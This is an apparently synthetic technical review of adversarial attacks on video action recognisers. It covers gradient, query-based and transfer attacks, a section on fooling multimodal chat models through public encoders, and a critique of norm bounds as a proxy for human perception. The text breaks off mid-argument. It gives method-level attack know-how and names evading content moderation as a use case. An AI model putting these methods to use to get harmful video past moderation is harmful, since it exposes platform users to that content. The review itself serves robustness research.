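# Unrestricted and norm-bounded adversarial perturbations in video classifiers

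## Video recognisers and adversarial examples

A video recogniser is a neural network that assigns an action label, such as "archery" or "haircut", to a short video. An adversarial perturbation is a deliberate change to the video that makes the recogniser mislabel it, while a person watching still recognises the action. The change can be noise too faint for viewers to notice, or a plainly visible shift in colour, lighting or style. Recognisers help to moderate uploads, analyse sports and medical footage and recommend videos, so reliably changing their output has practical consequences.

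### The clip as an array

Recognisers take in a fixed number of frames at a time, often 16 or 32, and this block of frames is a clip. (Dataset papers use the same word for a whole video of seven or ten seconds, which causes some confusion.) Numerically, a clip is an array of T × H × W × 3 values: T frames, each H pixels high and W pixels wide, with a red, a green and a blue value at every pixel. Tran, Bourdev and colleagues (2014), in *Learning Spatiotemporal Features with 3D Convolutional Networks*, built C3D, a network that takes 16 frames of 112 by 112 pixels and that attack papers still use as a target. Its input has

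16 × 112 × 112 × 3 = 602,112 values,

and an attacker can in principle adjust every one of them. Later networks often take more. I3D, which Carreira and Zisserman (2017), in *Quo Vadis, Action Recognition?*, introduced, trains on 64 frames of 224 by 224 pixels. That makes about 9.6 million values, against 150,528 for a single photograph of the same height and width.

A 16-frame clip at 25 frames per second lasts 0.64 seconds, a small fraction of most videos. To label a whole video, Tran and colleagues ran C3D on ten randomly chosen clips and averaged the predictions. To change a label assigned this way, an attack has to shift the average, not just the label of one clip.

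### How recognisers combine frames

A convolutional network slides small filters across an image and records how strongly each spot matches each filter. If the filters are two-dimensional and the input is a stack of frames, each filter outputs one flat image, so the time dimension is lost after the first layer. Tran and colleagues added time as a third filter dimension in their C3D network. Each C3D filter covers 3 by 3 pixels across three frames and outputs another stack of frames, so the next layer can also filter across time. When they varied filter depth in trial networks, filters one frame deep performed worst and filters three frames deep performed best.

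I3D builds the same kind of network from an image classifier. Carreira and Zisserman took each N × N filter of a network trained on photographs, repeated it N times along the time axis and divided the weights by N. A "boring" video made by repeating one photograph then produces the same response as the photograph did in the original network, so the video network starts with everything the image network had learned. The full I3D also has a second network of the same design that processes optical flow, a map of how each pixel moves between frames. Some attack papers omit this second network and attack only the one that processes colour frames.

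Another family processes only a sample of the frames. Wang, Xiong and colleagues pointed out in *Temporal Segment Networks* (2016) that neighbouring frames are nearly identical, so computing on all of them is mostly wasteful. Their network, TSN, cuts the video into K equal segments (three in their training), takes one short snippet at random from each, scores each snippet separately and averages the scores. Because the average is the same in any order, TSN cannot infer the order of events, which distinguishes opening a box from closing it. Lin, Gan and Han addressed this in *TSM* (2018). TSM moves an eighth of each frame's feature maps one frame forward and another eighth one frame back, so that an ordinary two-dimensional filter works on a mixture of three neighbouring frames without any extra arithmetic.

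Instead of sliding a filter over the clip, transformers cut it into patches, turn each patch into a vector (a token), and combine each token with others according to learned weights, an operation called attention. *Is Space-Time Attention All You Need for Video Understanding?* (Bertasius, Wang and Torresani, 2021) introduced TimeSformer, which cuts frames of 224 by 224 pixels into patches of 16 by 16, giving 196 patches per frame and 1,568 for its usual 8 frames. Comparing each patch with all 1,568 patches and one extra token used for classification would take 1,569 comparisons per patch. TimeSformer instead compares each patch with the patches at the same position in other frames, then with the patches in its own frame, which takes 206 comparisons.

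*Video Swin Transformer* (2021) describes a different way to reduce computation. The model applies attention only within small blocks of space and time, and shifts the blocks between layers so that information can cross their borders. According to a review, *Recent Deep Learning in Crowd Behaviour Analysis* (2025), each of its tokens covers 4 by 4 pixels across 2 frames, with 3 colour values per pixel, for a total of 96 values.

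Transformers usually need a lot of labelled video. *VideoMAE* (2022) presents a way to train them first without labels, by masking 90 to 95% of a video and having the network reconstruct the missing part. So much can be masked because much of a video's content repeats from frame to frame. After further training on labels, the network reached 87.4% accuracy on the Kinetics-400 dataset without any outside data.

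These networks depend little on motion on the datasets that attack papers favour. When Bertasius and colleagues removed attention across time from TimeSformer, its accuracy on Kinetics-400 fell from 78.0% to 76.9%. On Something-Something V2, where labels depend on the course of a movement, it fell from 59.5% to 36.6%. Lin and colleagues found the same pattern when they added the shift to TSN, which raised accuracy by 3.5 percentage points on Kinetics and 31.3 on Something-Something V2. Single frames therefore appear to contain most of what a recogniser needs for Kinetics. This gives some reason to expect that changing appearance while leaving motion intact can be enough to change the predicted label.

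### The datasets

Three datasets recur in the attack literature. The oldest still in regular use is HMDB-51, whose 51 classes range from "smile" and "drink" to "punch" and "shoot gun". The official page, Serre Lab's *HMDB51*, lists 6,849 short videos from films and the web, but several papers report 6,766.

Soomro, Zamir and Shah (2012), in *UCF101*, collected 13,320 YouTube clips of 101 actions, all at 25 frames per second and 320 by 240 pixels, with a mean length of 7.21 seconds. Many of the clips are similar, because they come in groups of four to seven that may share a background or an actor. Kay, Carreira and colleagues (2017), in *The Kinetics Human Action Video Dataset*, traced the whole set to about 2,500 original videos, one of which supplied seven shots of the same person brushing their hair.

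Kinetics-400 has 400 classes and 306,245 clips of about ten seconds, each from a different YouTube video. Kay and colleagues included a clip only if at least three paid workers confirmed that they could see the action. They published the dataset as a list of links and time stamps, and some of the videos have since become unavailable, probably because uploaders took them down. In *A Short Note on the Kinetics-700-2020 Human Action Dataset*, Smaira, Carreira and colleagues (2020) report an average of 683 clips per class, or about 273,000 in total. Two papers that report results on Kinetics-400 may therefore have used somewhat different clips.

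### Goals and access of an attacker

A recogniser f assigns a label to a video clip x, whose true label is y. An adversarial example is an altered clip x′ that f misclassifies although a person would still label it y. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, so that f(x′) ≠ y, while a targeted attack must produce a specific label t that the attacker chose beforehand, so that f(x′) = t.

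The attacker's goal is one part of a threat model, which specifies what the attacker wants, knows and may change. The attacker's knowledge makes the largest practical difference. In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network and all its weights and can compute a gradient, which gives the direction in which a small change to each of the video's 602,112 values increases the network's error. The attack keeps the weights fixed and changes the video to increase the error, usually in many small steps, whereas training changes the weights to reduce it. A targeted attack instead changes the video to reduce the error on the chosen label t.

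An attacker without access to the model's weights is in a black-box setting, but may still be able to submit videos and read the outputs. Each submission is called a query. In *Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models*, Jiang, Ma and colleagues (2019) let the attacker see only the top label and its probability, and stopped each attack after 300,000 queries. This output is enough to estimate a gradient. The attacker submits one copy of the video with random noise added and another with the same noise subtracted, then checks which one moved the score in the desired direction. Repeating this enough times gives a usable estimate. The number of queries needed grows with the number of values to be estimated, and Jiang and colleagues estimate that a video generally requires about a hundred times as many as an image, unless the attacker finds a more efficient method.

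Targeted attacks need far more queries than untargeted ones under these rules. Against I3D on UCF-101, V-BAD, the method of Jiang and colleagues, needed an average of 3,642 queries for an untargeted success and 60,687 for a targeted one. This is partly because the attacker sees the probability of the target label t only while t is the top label. V-BAD therefore starts from a different video that belongs to class t and changes it step by step towards the original, keeping t as the top label throughout.

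An attacker who cannot query the target has to rely on transfer. He runs a white-box attack on his own model, called a surrogate, and hopes that the result also works on the target. It often does to some extent, even between networks of different design, but the success is hard to predict. Transfer and query-based attacks also combine well. V-BAD gets a rough direction for the perturbation from surrogates trained only on photographs, then uses queries to correct it.

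Threat models also differ in whether each video needs its own perturbation. Most attacks in this literature compute one for each video, without time pressure. Others look for a single universal perturbation that works on any video and that an attacker could add to a live stream, but Cao, Xiao and colleagues (2022) note in *StyleFool* that universal perturbations work only for untargeted attacks.

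### Counting successes

The standard measure is the attack success rate (ASR). Plinskiy, Gushchin and colleagues (2026), in *VCR-Bench*, a benchmark that covers 30 recognisers and 14 attacks, define it as

ASR = successful attacks / videos that the recogniser first got right.

Attack success rate (ASR) depends on whether it counts only videos that the classifier labelled correctly before the attack. The C3D network that Cao and colleagues attacked was right on 67.1% of unmodified HMDB-51 videos, so if all videos counted, an untargeted "attack" that changed nothing would succeed about a third of the time. Jiang and colleagues drew their test videos only from those that the target classified correctly. Cao and colleagues define ASR more loosely, as the share of adversarial videos that mislead the classifier.

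Success rates also depend on the query limit. Both of these papers count an attack as failed once it passes 300,000 queries, and Cao and colleagues argue that a query-based attack with no limit would always succeed eventually. The labels also add some noise. A Kinetics video of someone texting while driving has only one label, although "texting" and "driving a car" are both classes in the dataset. An untargeted attack that changes the output from "texting" to "driving a car" therefore counts as a success even though the new label is also correct.

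### Getting past automatic moderation

The papers most readily cite content moderation as a practical case. Platforms receive more video than people can check, so they leave part of the screening to classifiers. Cao and colleagues describe a scenario in which someone alters a violent or pornographic video until the classifier classifies it as harmless, then uploads it for the public to watch. Plinskiy and colleagues give the same example, along with tampering in surveillance and sports analysis.

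An uploader trying to get violence or propaganda past a classifier must keep the content recognisable to viewers. But viewers may never see the original, so they may not mind a changed colour cast or a slightly odd texture. The uploader also needs the classifier to assign a harmless label, though any harmless label will do. This is less strict than a targeted attack, which requires a specific label, and slightly stricter than an untargeted attack, which can succeed by replacing one forbidden label with another.

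The experiments differ from this scenario. They target recognisers of actions such as archery and haircuts, which return a probability with every answer, whereas a platform that only accepts or removes an upload would reveal much less. A platform would also very likely notice 300,000 near-identical uploads from one user. The results are therefore better evidence of how recognisers fail than of how easily a particular moderation system would.

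By definition, a person would still give an adversarial example its true label. No program can check this directly, so researchers use two kinds of condition in its place. A norm-bounded perturbation, which many papers call "restricted", must stay within a fixed limit, ε, on some mathematical measure of size. For instance, Plinskiy and colleagues allow their white-box attacks to change each colour value by at most 8 steps on the scale from 0 to 255. An unrestricted perturbation has no such limit. The attacker may recolour the whole scene or, as StyleFool does, give it the style of another picture, provided that the video keeps its meaning and looks natural.

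## Norm-bounded perturbations of video

A norm expresses the size of a whole perturbation as a single number. Let δ = x′ − x be the difference between the altered clip and the original. For a clip of C3D's size, δ has 602,112 entries, one for each colour value. Attack papers measure it with three norms:

- L-0, written ‖δ‖₀, is the number of entries that are not zero.
- L-2, written ‖δ‖₂, is the square root of the sum of the squared entries.
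- L-infinity, written ‖δ‖∞, is the largest absolute value of any entry.

An L-0 budget limits how many values the attacker may change, but not how much each may change. An L-infinity budget of ε lets the attacker change every value, but none by more than ε. An L-2 budget lets the attacker make either a few large changes or many small ones.

Most attacks on video use L-infinity. Papers write the budget either on the 0–255 scale of colour values or on a scale from 0 to 1, so "8" and "8/255" mean the same thing. An L-infinity budget also sets a ceiling on the L-2 norm, which the perturbation reaches when every one of the n values moves by the full ε:

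‖δ‖₂ ≤ ε√n = (8/255) × √602,112 ≈ 0.0314 × 776 ≈ 24.3

An attacker limited only by an L-2 budget of 24.3 could instead change every value in one of the 16 frames by 32/255. The largest L-2 norm possible under an L-infinity limit also depends on the clip's length and resolution. At a limit of 8/255, it is about 12.2 for a single 224 by 224 pixel photograph and 97.4 for a 64-frame I3D clip. A fixed L-2 budget therefore becomes stricter per value as clips get longer, while an L-infinity budget stays the same, which is convenient for comparing recognisers that take different inputs.

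### Following the gradient

A white-box attack tries to increase the recogniser's error, called the loss. This is usually the cross-entropy, J = −log P(y | x′), where P is the probability that the recogniser assigns to the true label. The loss is 0.11 when that probability is 90% and 2.30 when it is 10%. Backpropagation, which also computes gradients in training, then gives the slope of J with respect to each colour value.

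The iterative fast gradient sign method (I-FGSM), which some papers call BIM, repeats one update:

δ_new = clip( δ + α · sign(∇J(x + δ, y)) )

The sign function keeps only the direction of each slope, so every value moves up or down by the same step α. The clip function then moves any entry of δ below −ε or above ε to the nearer limit. Suppose a red value starts at 100, the budget is 8 and the step is 2. Four upward steps bring it to 108, and a fifth would bring it to 110, but clipping returns it to 108. The attack must also keep every colour value between 0 and 255.

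Under an L-infinity budget, using only the sign of each slope and ignoring its size is the best choice for a loss that behaves linearly, because each value has its own limit and changing one value less does not let another change more. The small effects of these changes add up. If the slopes had an average magnitude of 0.0001 per value (an invented figure), moving all 602,112 values by 8/255 in the right direction would increase the loss by about 1.9, reducing a 90% probability for the true label to about 14%. Real losses curve, so an attack recomputes the gradient after each small step. FGSM, the one-step version with α = ε, computes the gradient only once.

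Projected gradient descent (PGD) is a more general name for essentially the same loop. Projection moves a point that has left the permitted region to the nearest point inside it. For L-infinity, this is the clipping above, while for L-2 it scales all of δ down by the same factor. PGD usually starts at a random point within the bound, whereas I-FGSM starts at the original clip. A targeted attack uses the loss for the chosen label t and subtracts the signed step instead of adding it.

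### Estimating the gradient from queries

Natural evolution strategies (NES) estimate ∇J from pairs of queries, one with random noise added to the clip and one with the same noise subtracted. For noise patterns u, a small scale σ and λ queries, and so λ/2 pairs, the estimate is

g ≈ (1/λσ) · Σ u · [J(x + σu) − J(x − σu)]

The PGD loop then uses g in place of the true gradient.

A 32-frame clip of 224 by 224 pixels has about 4.8 million values, and 96 queries explore only 48 directions among them. Jiang and colleagues designed V-BAD in 2019 to estimate far fewer numbers. Each of its steps proceeds as follows:

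1. Three networks trained on photographs process the frames one by one. For an untargeted attack, V-BAD computes how to change each frame so that the networks' internal features move towards those of random noise. For a targeted attack, it uses features from a video of the target class instead. It keeps only the signs of the result.
2. V-BAD divides this borrowed pattern into a grid of 8 by 8 patches per frame.
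3. NES estimates one weight per patch by querying the video recogniser. A negative weight reverses the patch.
4. The weighted patches together serve as the gradient for one PGD step.

For 32 frames this leaves 2,048 weights to estimate instead of millions of values. Jiang and colleagues set ε to 0.05 on the 0–1 scale, or 12.75 on the 0–255 scale, and took one test video from each class. Besides I3D they attacked a CNN+LSTM, which extracts features from single frames and passes them in sequence to a recurrent network. Their baseline applied NES to every colour value separately. On UCF-101 they found:

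| Target and goal | V-BAD: mean queries (success) | Value-by-value NES: mean queries (success) |
|---|---|---|
| I3D, untargeted | 3,642 (100%) | 11,571 (98.0%) |
| I3D, targeted | 60,687 (98.0%) | 104,986 (96.0%) |
| CNN+LSTM, untargeted | 784 (100%) | 12,628 (100%) |
| CNN+LSTM, targeted | 84,294 (93.1%) | 159,723 (60.4%) |

The means exclude failed attacks, all of which reached the 300,000-query limit. The last row therefore understates V-BAD's advantage, because nearly 40% of the baseline's attempts failed.

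The reason the borrowed patterns help is less clear. Jiang and colleagues compared them with the true gradient on 50 videos, using cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones. Before correction, the borrowed patterns scored −0.0003, so they contained almost no information about which way to move. After correction they scored 0.0047, against 0.0030 for value-by-value NES. The local structure of the patterns probably matters more than their direction. When Jiang and colleagues replaced the grid with randomly scattered groups of values, which destroys that structure, the average number of queries needed for a targeted attack in a smaller test rose from 49,797 to 77,881. The low scores also show that an attack can succeed with a very poor estimate of the gradient if it takes enough steps.

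### Perturbing selected frames and regions

Neighbouring frames are often similar, so an attacker may not need to change all of them. *Heuristic Black-box Adversarial Attacks on Video Recognition Models* (Wei, Chen and colleagues, 2019) uses this redundancy to reduce the number of queries. An earlier white-box attack concentrated its changes on a few frames by penalising the sum of the frames' separate L-2 norms. A black-box attacker has no gradients and has to find the important frames by trial.

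The method extends Opt-attack, an image attack that works in the opposite order from I-FGSM. It starts with a video that the recogniser already assigns to another class and draws a straight line from the original video towards it. It queries the recogniser repeatedly to find the point on this line where the label changes, then adjusts the line's direction to bring that point closer to the original. To choose each adjustment, it makes small random changes to the direction and measures how the distance changes, averaging over 20 trials.

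Wei and colleagues restrict the starting direction to selected frames and regions. To rank the frames by importance, they remove the perturbation from each frame separately and query the recogniser. A frame contributes little if the recogniser still gives the wrong label with high probability. They then drop frames, starting with the least important, and accept a smaller set only if the label stays wrong and the average size of the perturbation stays under a limit. Within the remaining frames, a standard saliency detector selects the regions that stand out, usually the foreground. The method changes 60% of the frame area in untargeted attacks and 80% in targeted ones.

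In untargeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, the median number of queries fell from 17,998 to 12,940, or 28%. Wei and colleagues claim a reduction of more than 28% on both datasets, but their figures for C3D on HMDB-51 (14,510 and 10,616) give 27%. Restricting the perturbation to salient regions saved more queries than selecting key frames, partly because the search for key frames used about 12% of the queries. In targeted attacks on C3D with UCF-101, frame selection alone increased the median from 207,945 queries to 313,229. Adding the restriction to salient regions reduced it to 167,217, but with a larger average perturbation. A likely reason, which Wei and colleagues also suggest, is that the salient parts of the original video have little to do with the class the attacker wants to imitate.

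All the attacks in the main comparison succeeded, but the method begins with a video that already has a wrong label, so the success rate matters less than how small the change can become. Wei and colleagues report its size as the mean absolute change per value, which was 3.0 over the whole clip and 5.5 within the selected regions in the C3D example. They set no L-infinity budget, so individual values can change by much more than the mean, and their query counts are not directly comparable with V-BAD's. The perturbations are only relatively sparse, since about 46% of the pixels still changed, which for a clip of C3D's size means an L-0 norm of roughly 275,000. When Wei and colleagues removed the limit on perturbation size during frame selection, the attack needed only 2.6 of 16 frames on average, with larger changes in each.

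### Transfer between video recognisers

Even the more query-efficient of these attacks need hundreds or thousands of queries per video. Transfer attacks need none, but they often fail. In *Boosting the Transferability of Video Adversarial Examples via Temporal Translation*, Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021) attributed part of the problem to recognisers relying on different frames. They ranked the frames of 400 Kinetics clips by their importance to each of six recognisers, for example by blanking a frame and measuring how much the loss rose. The rankings agreed only weakly across recognisers. A perturbation tuned to the frames most important to the surrogate can therefore miss those most important to the target.

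Temporal translation (TT) makes the perturbation less dependent on exact timing. At each step, the attacker shifts the clip by up to seven frames forwards and backwards, with frames that leave one end re-entering at the other. This gives 15 versions including the original. The attacker computes a gradient for each version, shifts it back into the original order, and takes a weighted average:

g = Σ wᵢ · shift₋ᵢ( ∇J(shiftᵢ(x + δ), y) ), for i from −7 to 7

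Smaller shifts get larger weights. The attacker then uses the combined gradient for the usual update within the L-infinity bound. Each step takes 15 gradient computations instead of one, but the attacker runs them all on their own surrogate model.

The experiments used 50-layer and 101-layer versions of three designs, making six recognisers in total. The non-local network (NL) is an I3D with extra blocks that relate distant parts of the clip. SlowFast processes frames at two rates, one for appearance and one for motion, and the temporal pyramid network (TPN) combines features that describe several speeds of action. Wei and colleagues used the 101-layer versions as surrogates and chose one clip per class that all six recognisers had classified correctly. They limited perturbations to 16 on the 0–255 scale, twice the limit of 8 that Plinskiy and colleagues set for their white-box attacks. They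 report an average success rate of 61.56% on Kinetics-400 and 48.60% on UCF-101.

In a test with the NL surrogate, one large step transferred better than ten small steps, with average success rates of 65.56% and 43.37%. The extra steps appear to fit the perturbation more closely to the surrogate. Momentum, which adds a running average of earlier gradients to each new one, reduces this problem. A ten-step momentum attack succeeded in 40.60% of cases on Kinetics-400, and adding TT raised this to 63.50%. TT helped much less when TPN was the surrogate. Wei and colleagues infer that TPN is less sensitive to temporal patterns, so TT would have less to correct.

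### Transfer from image models

The next attack from the same group does without a video surrogate. Wei, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Cross-Modal Transferable Adversarial Attacks from Images to Videos*, used networks trained only on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. They had observed that the features in the early and middle layers of these networks resemble those of video recognisers. Their image-to-video attack (I2V) treats each frame as a separate photograph and searches for a perturbation that minimises

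cos( g(xᵢ + δᵢ), g(xᵢ) )

where xᵢ is frame i, δᵢ is its perturbation and g gives the features at a middle layer of the image network. A cosine of zero means that the new features are perpendicular to the old ones. The attacker needs no action label, because the attack only has to move the features away from where they were. I2V runs 60 optimisation steps per frame, limits each δᵢ to 16 on the 0–255 scale, and puts the frames back together in order.

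Wei and colleagues tested I2V on the same three pairs of recognisers. With an ensemble of four image networks, its average success rate was 77.88% on Kinetics-400 and 65.68% on UCF-101. On Kinetics-400 the rates ranged from 65.00% against the 101-layer NL to 88.00% against the 50-layer TPN. Both averages are higher than TT's at the same budget, although I2V does not use the order of frames. This fits the earlier evidence that recognisers can identify many Kinetics actions from single frames.

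I2V's success seems to come partly from the similarity between its surrogate and target models. All six video recognisers use three-dimensional versions of ResNet, a widely used image network, and ResNet-101 was one of the four image surrogates. Used alone, ResNet-101 had an average success rate of 75.0% on Kinetics-400, almost as high as the full ensemble, while the other three averaged between 54% and 58%. The experiments included no video transformer, so how well the method works on targets that aren't based on ResNet remains untested. On Kinetics-400, several conventional transfer attacks did better than I2V when they used the video model TPN-101 as a surrogate.

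### Attacking through a public encoder

Many video systems now start from a foundation model, a large network trained on broad data and published for others to adapt, so an attacker can download the same network. *From Pretrain to Pain* (Lu, Yu and colleagues, November 2025) studies an attacker who has this public encoder but doesn't know the task or training data of the system built on it. Its method, the Transferable Video Attack (TVA), keeps the L-infinity bound and the signed, momentum-based update but changes the loss.

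The encoder turns frame t of the original clip into a list of features zₜ, and frame t of the altered clip into zₜ′. TVA maximises the sum of three terms. One is the feature loss, the total absolute difference between the original and altered features. Another is a contrastive loss, which compares each frame with the others in the batch. For an original frame t it is

−log [ exp(zₜ · zₜ′ / τ) / Σⱼ exp(zₜ · zⱼ′ / τ) ]

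where τ controls how strongly the closest matches dominate. This grows when the features of an altered frame match those of its own original less well than other frames do. Lu and colleagues compute it in both directions, from original to altered and back, and take the average. The remaining term is the temporal-consistency loss for a clip of T frames:

(1/(T − 1)) · Σ [ 1 − cos(zₜ′, zₜ₊₁′) ]

Despite its name, this term increases as the features of neighbouring frames become less alike, so maximising it reduces temporal consistency inside the encoder. It does not measure whether a viewer would see the video flicker.

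Lu and colleagues measured the effect of each loss term on temporal action detection, where a model must find when each action in a long video begins and ends. With a budget of 8/255, the feature loss alone lowered mean average precision, averaged over four detectors, from about 50% to 9.93%. Adding the temporal-consistency loss, the term most specific to video, lowered it only to 9.07%, while adding the contrastive loss instead lowered it to 1.42%. All three terms together lowered it to 1.23%.

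Lu and colleagues tested action recognition by asking multimodal chat models questions about videos from SEEDBench, a question-answering benchmark, whereas the earlier papers attacked classifiers with a fixed list of classes such as Kinetics-400. They measured the share of correct answers that became wrong after the attack. At 8/255 and 20 steps, TVA changed 71.88% of VideoLLaVA's correct action recognition answers, 57.14% of VideoChat2's and 76.06% of LLaVA-NeXT's. The ordinary momentum attack did better on VideoChat2, at 66.07%.

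These percentages are based on few questions. Lu and colleagues drew 100 videos per task and counted only those for which a model had first answered correctly. The reported rates match fractions of 32, 56 and 71 questions for the three models, so the ordinary attack's lead on VideoChat2 amounts to about five answers. The attacker also had a large advantage, because it knew the part of the model that processes the video, though not the language model that produces the answers. For VideoLLaVA, for example, Lu and colleagues computed the perturbations on LanguageBind, the encoder that VideoLLaVA uses.

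The commercial models were a harder test because the attacker did not have their encoders. Lu and colleagues computed perturbations on SigLIP, a public image-text encoder, and doubled the budget to 16/255. On the same action recognition task, they report success rates of 48.8% against Gemini-2.0-flash and 33.3% against GPT5-mini. They do not report how often these two models change a correct answer when the video contains random noise of the same size, or when asked again about the unaltered video. Chat models can give different answers to the same question, so some of the changed answers may be unrelated to the attack. The results are reason to suspect that perturbations transfer to closed commercial systems, but without those two controls it is unclear how much of the reported success the attack caused.

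## What a norm bound measures and what it misses

Researchers use a norm bound as a stand-in for human judgement. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (Carlini, Athalye and colleagues, 2019) describes the underlying assumption that a small change under the chosen measure does not alter the true class, so the classifier's output should not change either.

A norm bound would match human judgement exactly if every clip within the budget looked the same as the original (sufficiency) and every clip that looked the same lay within the budget (necessity). Sharif, Bauer and Reiter (2018) used these two conditions in *On the Suitability of Lp-norms for Creating and Preventing Adversarial Examples* and concluded that the bound meets neither.

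"Looks the same" can mean that viewers notice no difference, or only that they still recognise the action. An adversarial example requires only the second.

### Large changes that leave the action intact

Take a 16-frame C3D clip with values from 0 to 1 and add 0.1 to each of them, assuming that none starts above 0.9. The norms of this perturbation are

‖δ‖∞ = 0.1 = 25.5/255

‖δ‖₂ = 0.1 × √602,112 ≈ 77.6

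Both are about 3.2 times the largest values possible under an L-infinity budget of 8/255, and the L-0 norm is at its maximum because every entry has changed. Yet viewers see the same action, slightly brighter. An attack limited to 8/255 is not allowed to make this change, and a defence built for 8/255 offers no assurance against it.

Small movements can produce large norms. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) points out that moving an image sideways by one pixel is a subtle change to people but a large one under any L-p norm, because bright values replace dark ones along every edge. Starting a video one frame later has the same effect wherever something moves, and no viewer would notice.

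Sharif and colleagues measured two published examples in which slight rotations and shifts of 32 by 32 pixel photographs made a network label a dog as a cat and a horse as a truck. In each image, at least 3,010 of the 3,072 values had changed, at least one of them by 0.87 on the 0–1 scale, about 28 times a budget of 8/255. *Transfer of Adversarial Robustness Between Perturbation Types* (2019) notes that networks trained to resist L-infinity perturbations remain vulnerable to such movements, and argues that no single, easily defined type of perturbation is likely to be enough.

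### Small changes that viewers notice

We can compare adding 8/255 to every value of the clip with adding it in the odd frames and subtracting it in the even ones. The table includes the L-1 norm, the sum of the absolute values of all entries.

| Measure | Constant offset | Alternating offset |
|---|---|---|
| L-1 | 18,890 | 18,890 |
| L-2 | 24.3 | 24.3 |
| L-infinity | 8/255 | 8/255 |
| L-2 norm of the change in δ between neighbouring frames | 0 | 47.1 |

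The constant offset brightens the video faintly. The alternating one makes the whole picture jump by 16/255 between neighbouring frames, which at 25 frames per second is a flicker of 12.5 cycles per second. All three norms are the same for both perturbations because they ignore the sign and position of each entry. Shuffling the frames of δ, or even all 602,112 entries, would leave the norms unchanged. The value in the bottom row differs between the two because it depends on frame order. Some attacks use flicker deliberately.

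The same argument applies within a frame. Suppose an attacker adds 8/255 inside the letters of a slogan and subtracts it everywhere else. The norms are again the same as those of the constant offset, but viewers could probably read the slogan on a plain background. Gilmer and colleagues add that whether people notice a difference also depends on how long they look and whether they are searching for one.

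A norm bound can admit changes that alter what people see in an image. Sharif and colleagues tested this with 399 online participants, who each labelled 25 images. Some participants saw original images, some saw images altered to fool only a network, and others saw images altered to fool both the network and people. If separate groups give different labels to the original and altered versions, the two versions cannot look alike. In the L-0 study, which used handwritten digits from the MNIST dataset, changing about 4% of the pixels (roughly 31 of 784) reduced participants' accuracy to 3%. Sharif and colleagues stress that published attacks may still be imperceptible, because attack algorithms don't usually search for images that also fool people, even though the norm permits them.

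The case that a norm bound preserves labels is stronger for L-infinity than for the other norms. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, looked for the closest pairs of different digits in MNIST. The closest pair under L-0, a 3 and a 7, differed in 63 pixels and had an L-2 distance of 4.86. Changing every pixel of a digit by 0.3 usually leaves it readable but gives an L-2 distance of 8.4, so under L-2 the 3 is closer to the 7 than to a noisy copy of itself. Under L-infinity, the 3 and the 7 are 1.0 apart, the largest distance possible, compared with 0.3 for the noisy copy.

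A perturbation designed to change the label people give an image can still do so within an L-infinity budget. In *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020) searched MNIST for a digit of another class that became close to the original after a small shift or rotation, and used it to guide the perturbation. They counted an attack as successful if at least about 70% of human labellers agreed on a new digit. At a budget of 0.3, the automated search changed the human label for 21% of 100 images. At 0.4, it did so for 37%, and perturbations made by hand did so for 88%.

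Tramèr and colleagues tested these images on a network with a mathematical guarantee. For 87% of test images, its output was provably correct and constant under any perturbation of up to 0.4. On the altered images, its output matched the human labels in 60% of cases for the automated attack and 12% for the handmade one. The guarantee causes this failure because a network that must output "3" everywhere within the bound also outputs "3" where people have begun to see a 5. Tramèr and colleagues call these images invariance adversarial examples because the network fails to react to a real change. They also found that more robust models' outputs differed from human labels more often.

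*Scaling Adversarial Training to Large Perturbation Bounds* (2022) explains the pattern with a simplified classification problem in which one feature is closely tied to the true label and many others are weakly tied to it. An attack on an ordinary classifier can succeed by changing the weak features, without changing the true label. A robust classifier relies on the strong feature, so an attack has to change that feature, which may also change the true label.

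These experiments are less worrying for video at current budgets. The MNIST budgets are 76.5/255 and 102/255, about five to thirteen times the 8/255 and 16/255 common in video attacks. Changing each pixel value by 8/255 is very unlikely to make a clip of archery look like a clip of a haircut. Tramèr and colleagues chose MNIST because it was the only vision task on which networks resisted large perturbations, and they expect the same trade-off on other tasks once training improves.

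L-2 budgets are riskier because an attacker can concentrate the whole perturbation in one place. In ImageNet photographs, Tramèr and colleagues replaced a goldfinch with a pineapple using a perturbation with an L-2 norm of 19. Changing every value in a 224 by 224 photograph by 16/255 gives a larger norm, 24.3. In a C3D clip, an L-2 budget of that size allows a change of 0.5 per value to a block of 7 by 7 pixels in all 16 frames. That could remove a small object that determines the label, such as the phone in a distant shot of someone texting.

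The frame-to-frame row in the table is a small step towards a better measure of distance, but Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing a fully correct measure is as hard as solving the classification problem. They call a distance aligned with human labels if, for any input x, everything with the same label as x is closer to it than anything with a different label. Anyone who had such a distance could classify every input correctly by taking one labelled example of each class and copying the label of the one nearest to x.

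### Whether attackers need small changes

Even a norm that matched perception would impose a limit that few attackers face. Gilmer and colleagues reviewed defence research motivated by security and found more than fifty papers that used essentially the same rules, in which the attacker receives a random input from the dataset and may change it within a norm bound. They compared these rules with what attackers of real systems may do, and distinguished five levels of attacker freedom.

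| Constraint | What the attacker may submit | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A given input, changed so that nobody can tell | None found |
| Content-preserving | A given input, changed in any way that keeps its content | A pirated broadcast |
| Non-suspicious | Anything that appears to people to be real | A disguised face at a guarded entrance |
| Content-constrained | Anything with the required content | Spam, or any objectionable video |
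| Unconstrained | Anything at all | A fake face that unlocks a stolen phone |

Of their examples, the pirated broadcast is the closest to attacks on video recognisers. Someone streams a pay-per-view boxing match without permission and has to evade a system that detects copyrighted footage. Viewers want the stream to stay up, so they tolerate cropping, an added border or a recording of a television screen, and the attacker has no reason to keep pixel changes within 8/255. An uploader trying to get violence past a moderation system is in a similar position, or an easier one if any violent video will do.

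Gilmer and colleagues could not find a convincing case in which the attacker must make an undetectable change. They acknowledge that subtlety often helps by giving the attacker deniability or delaying discovery, but an attacker who can't find a subtle change will still use an obvious one. Sometimes the easiest attack doesn't involve machine learning. Research on self-driving cars has often used stop signs with tiny alterations, but knocking the sign over is simpler and always works.

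### The case for keeping the bound

Carlini and colleagues accept much of this criticism. Their guide appeared seven months after the paper by Gilmer and colleagues, Goodfellow is an author of both, and it calls the norm-bounded threat model "highly limited". Their defence is that the model is well defined. Once researchers have fixed a distance D and a budget ε, robustness is a specific number, such as the expected worst-case loss

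E[ max L(f(x′), y) ], over all x′ with D(x, x′) < ε

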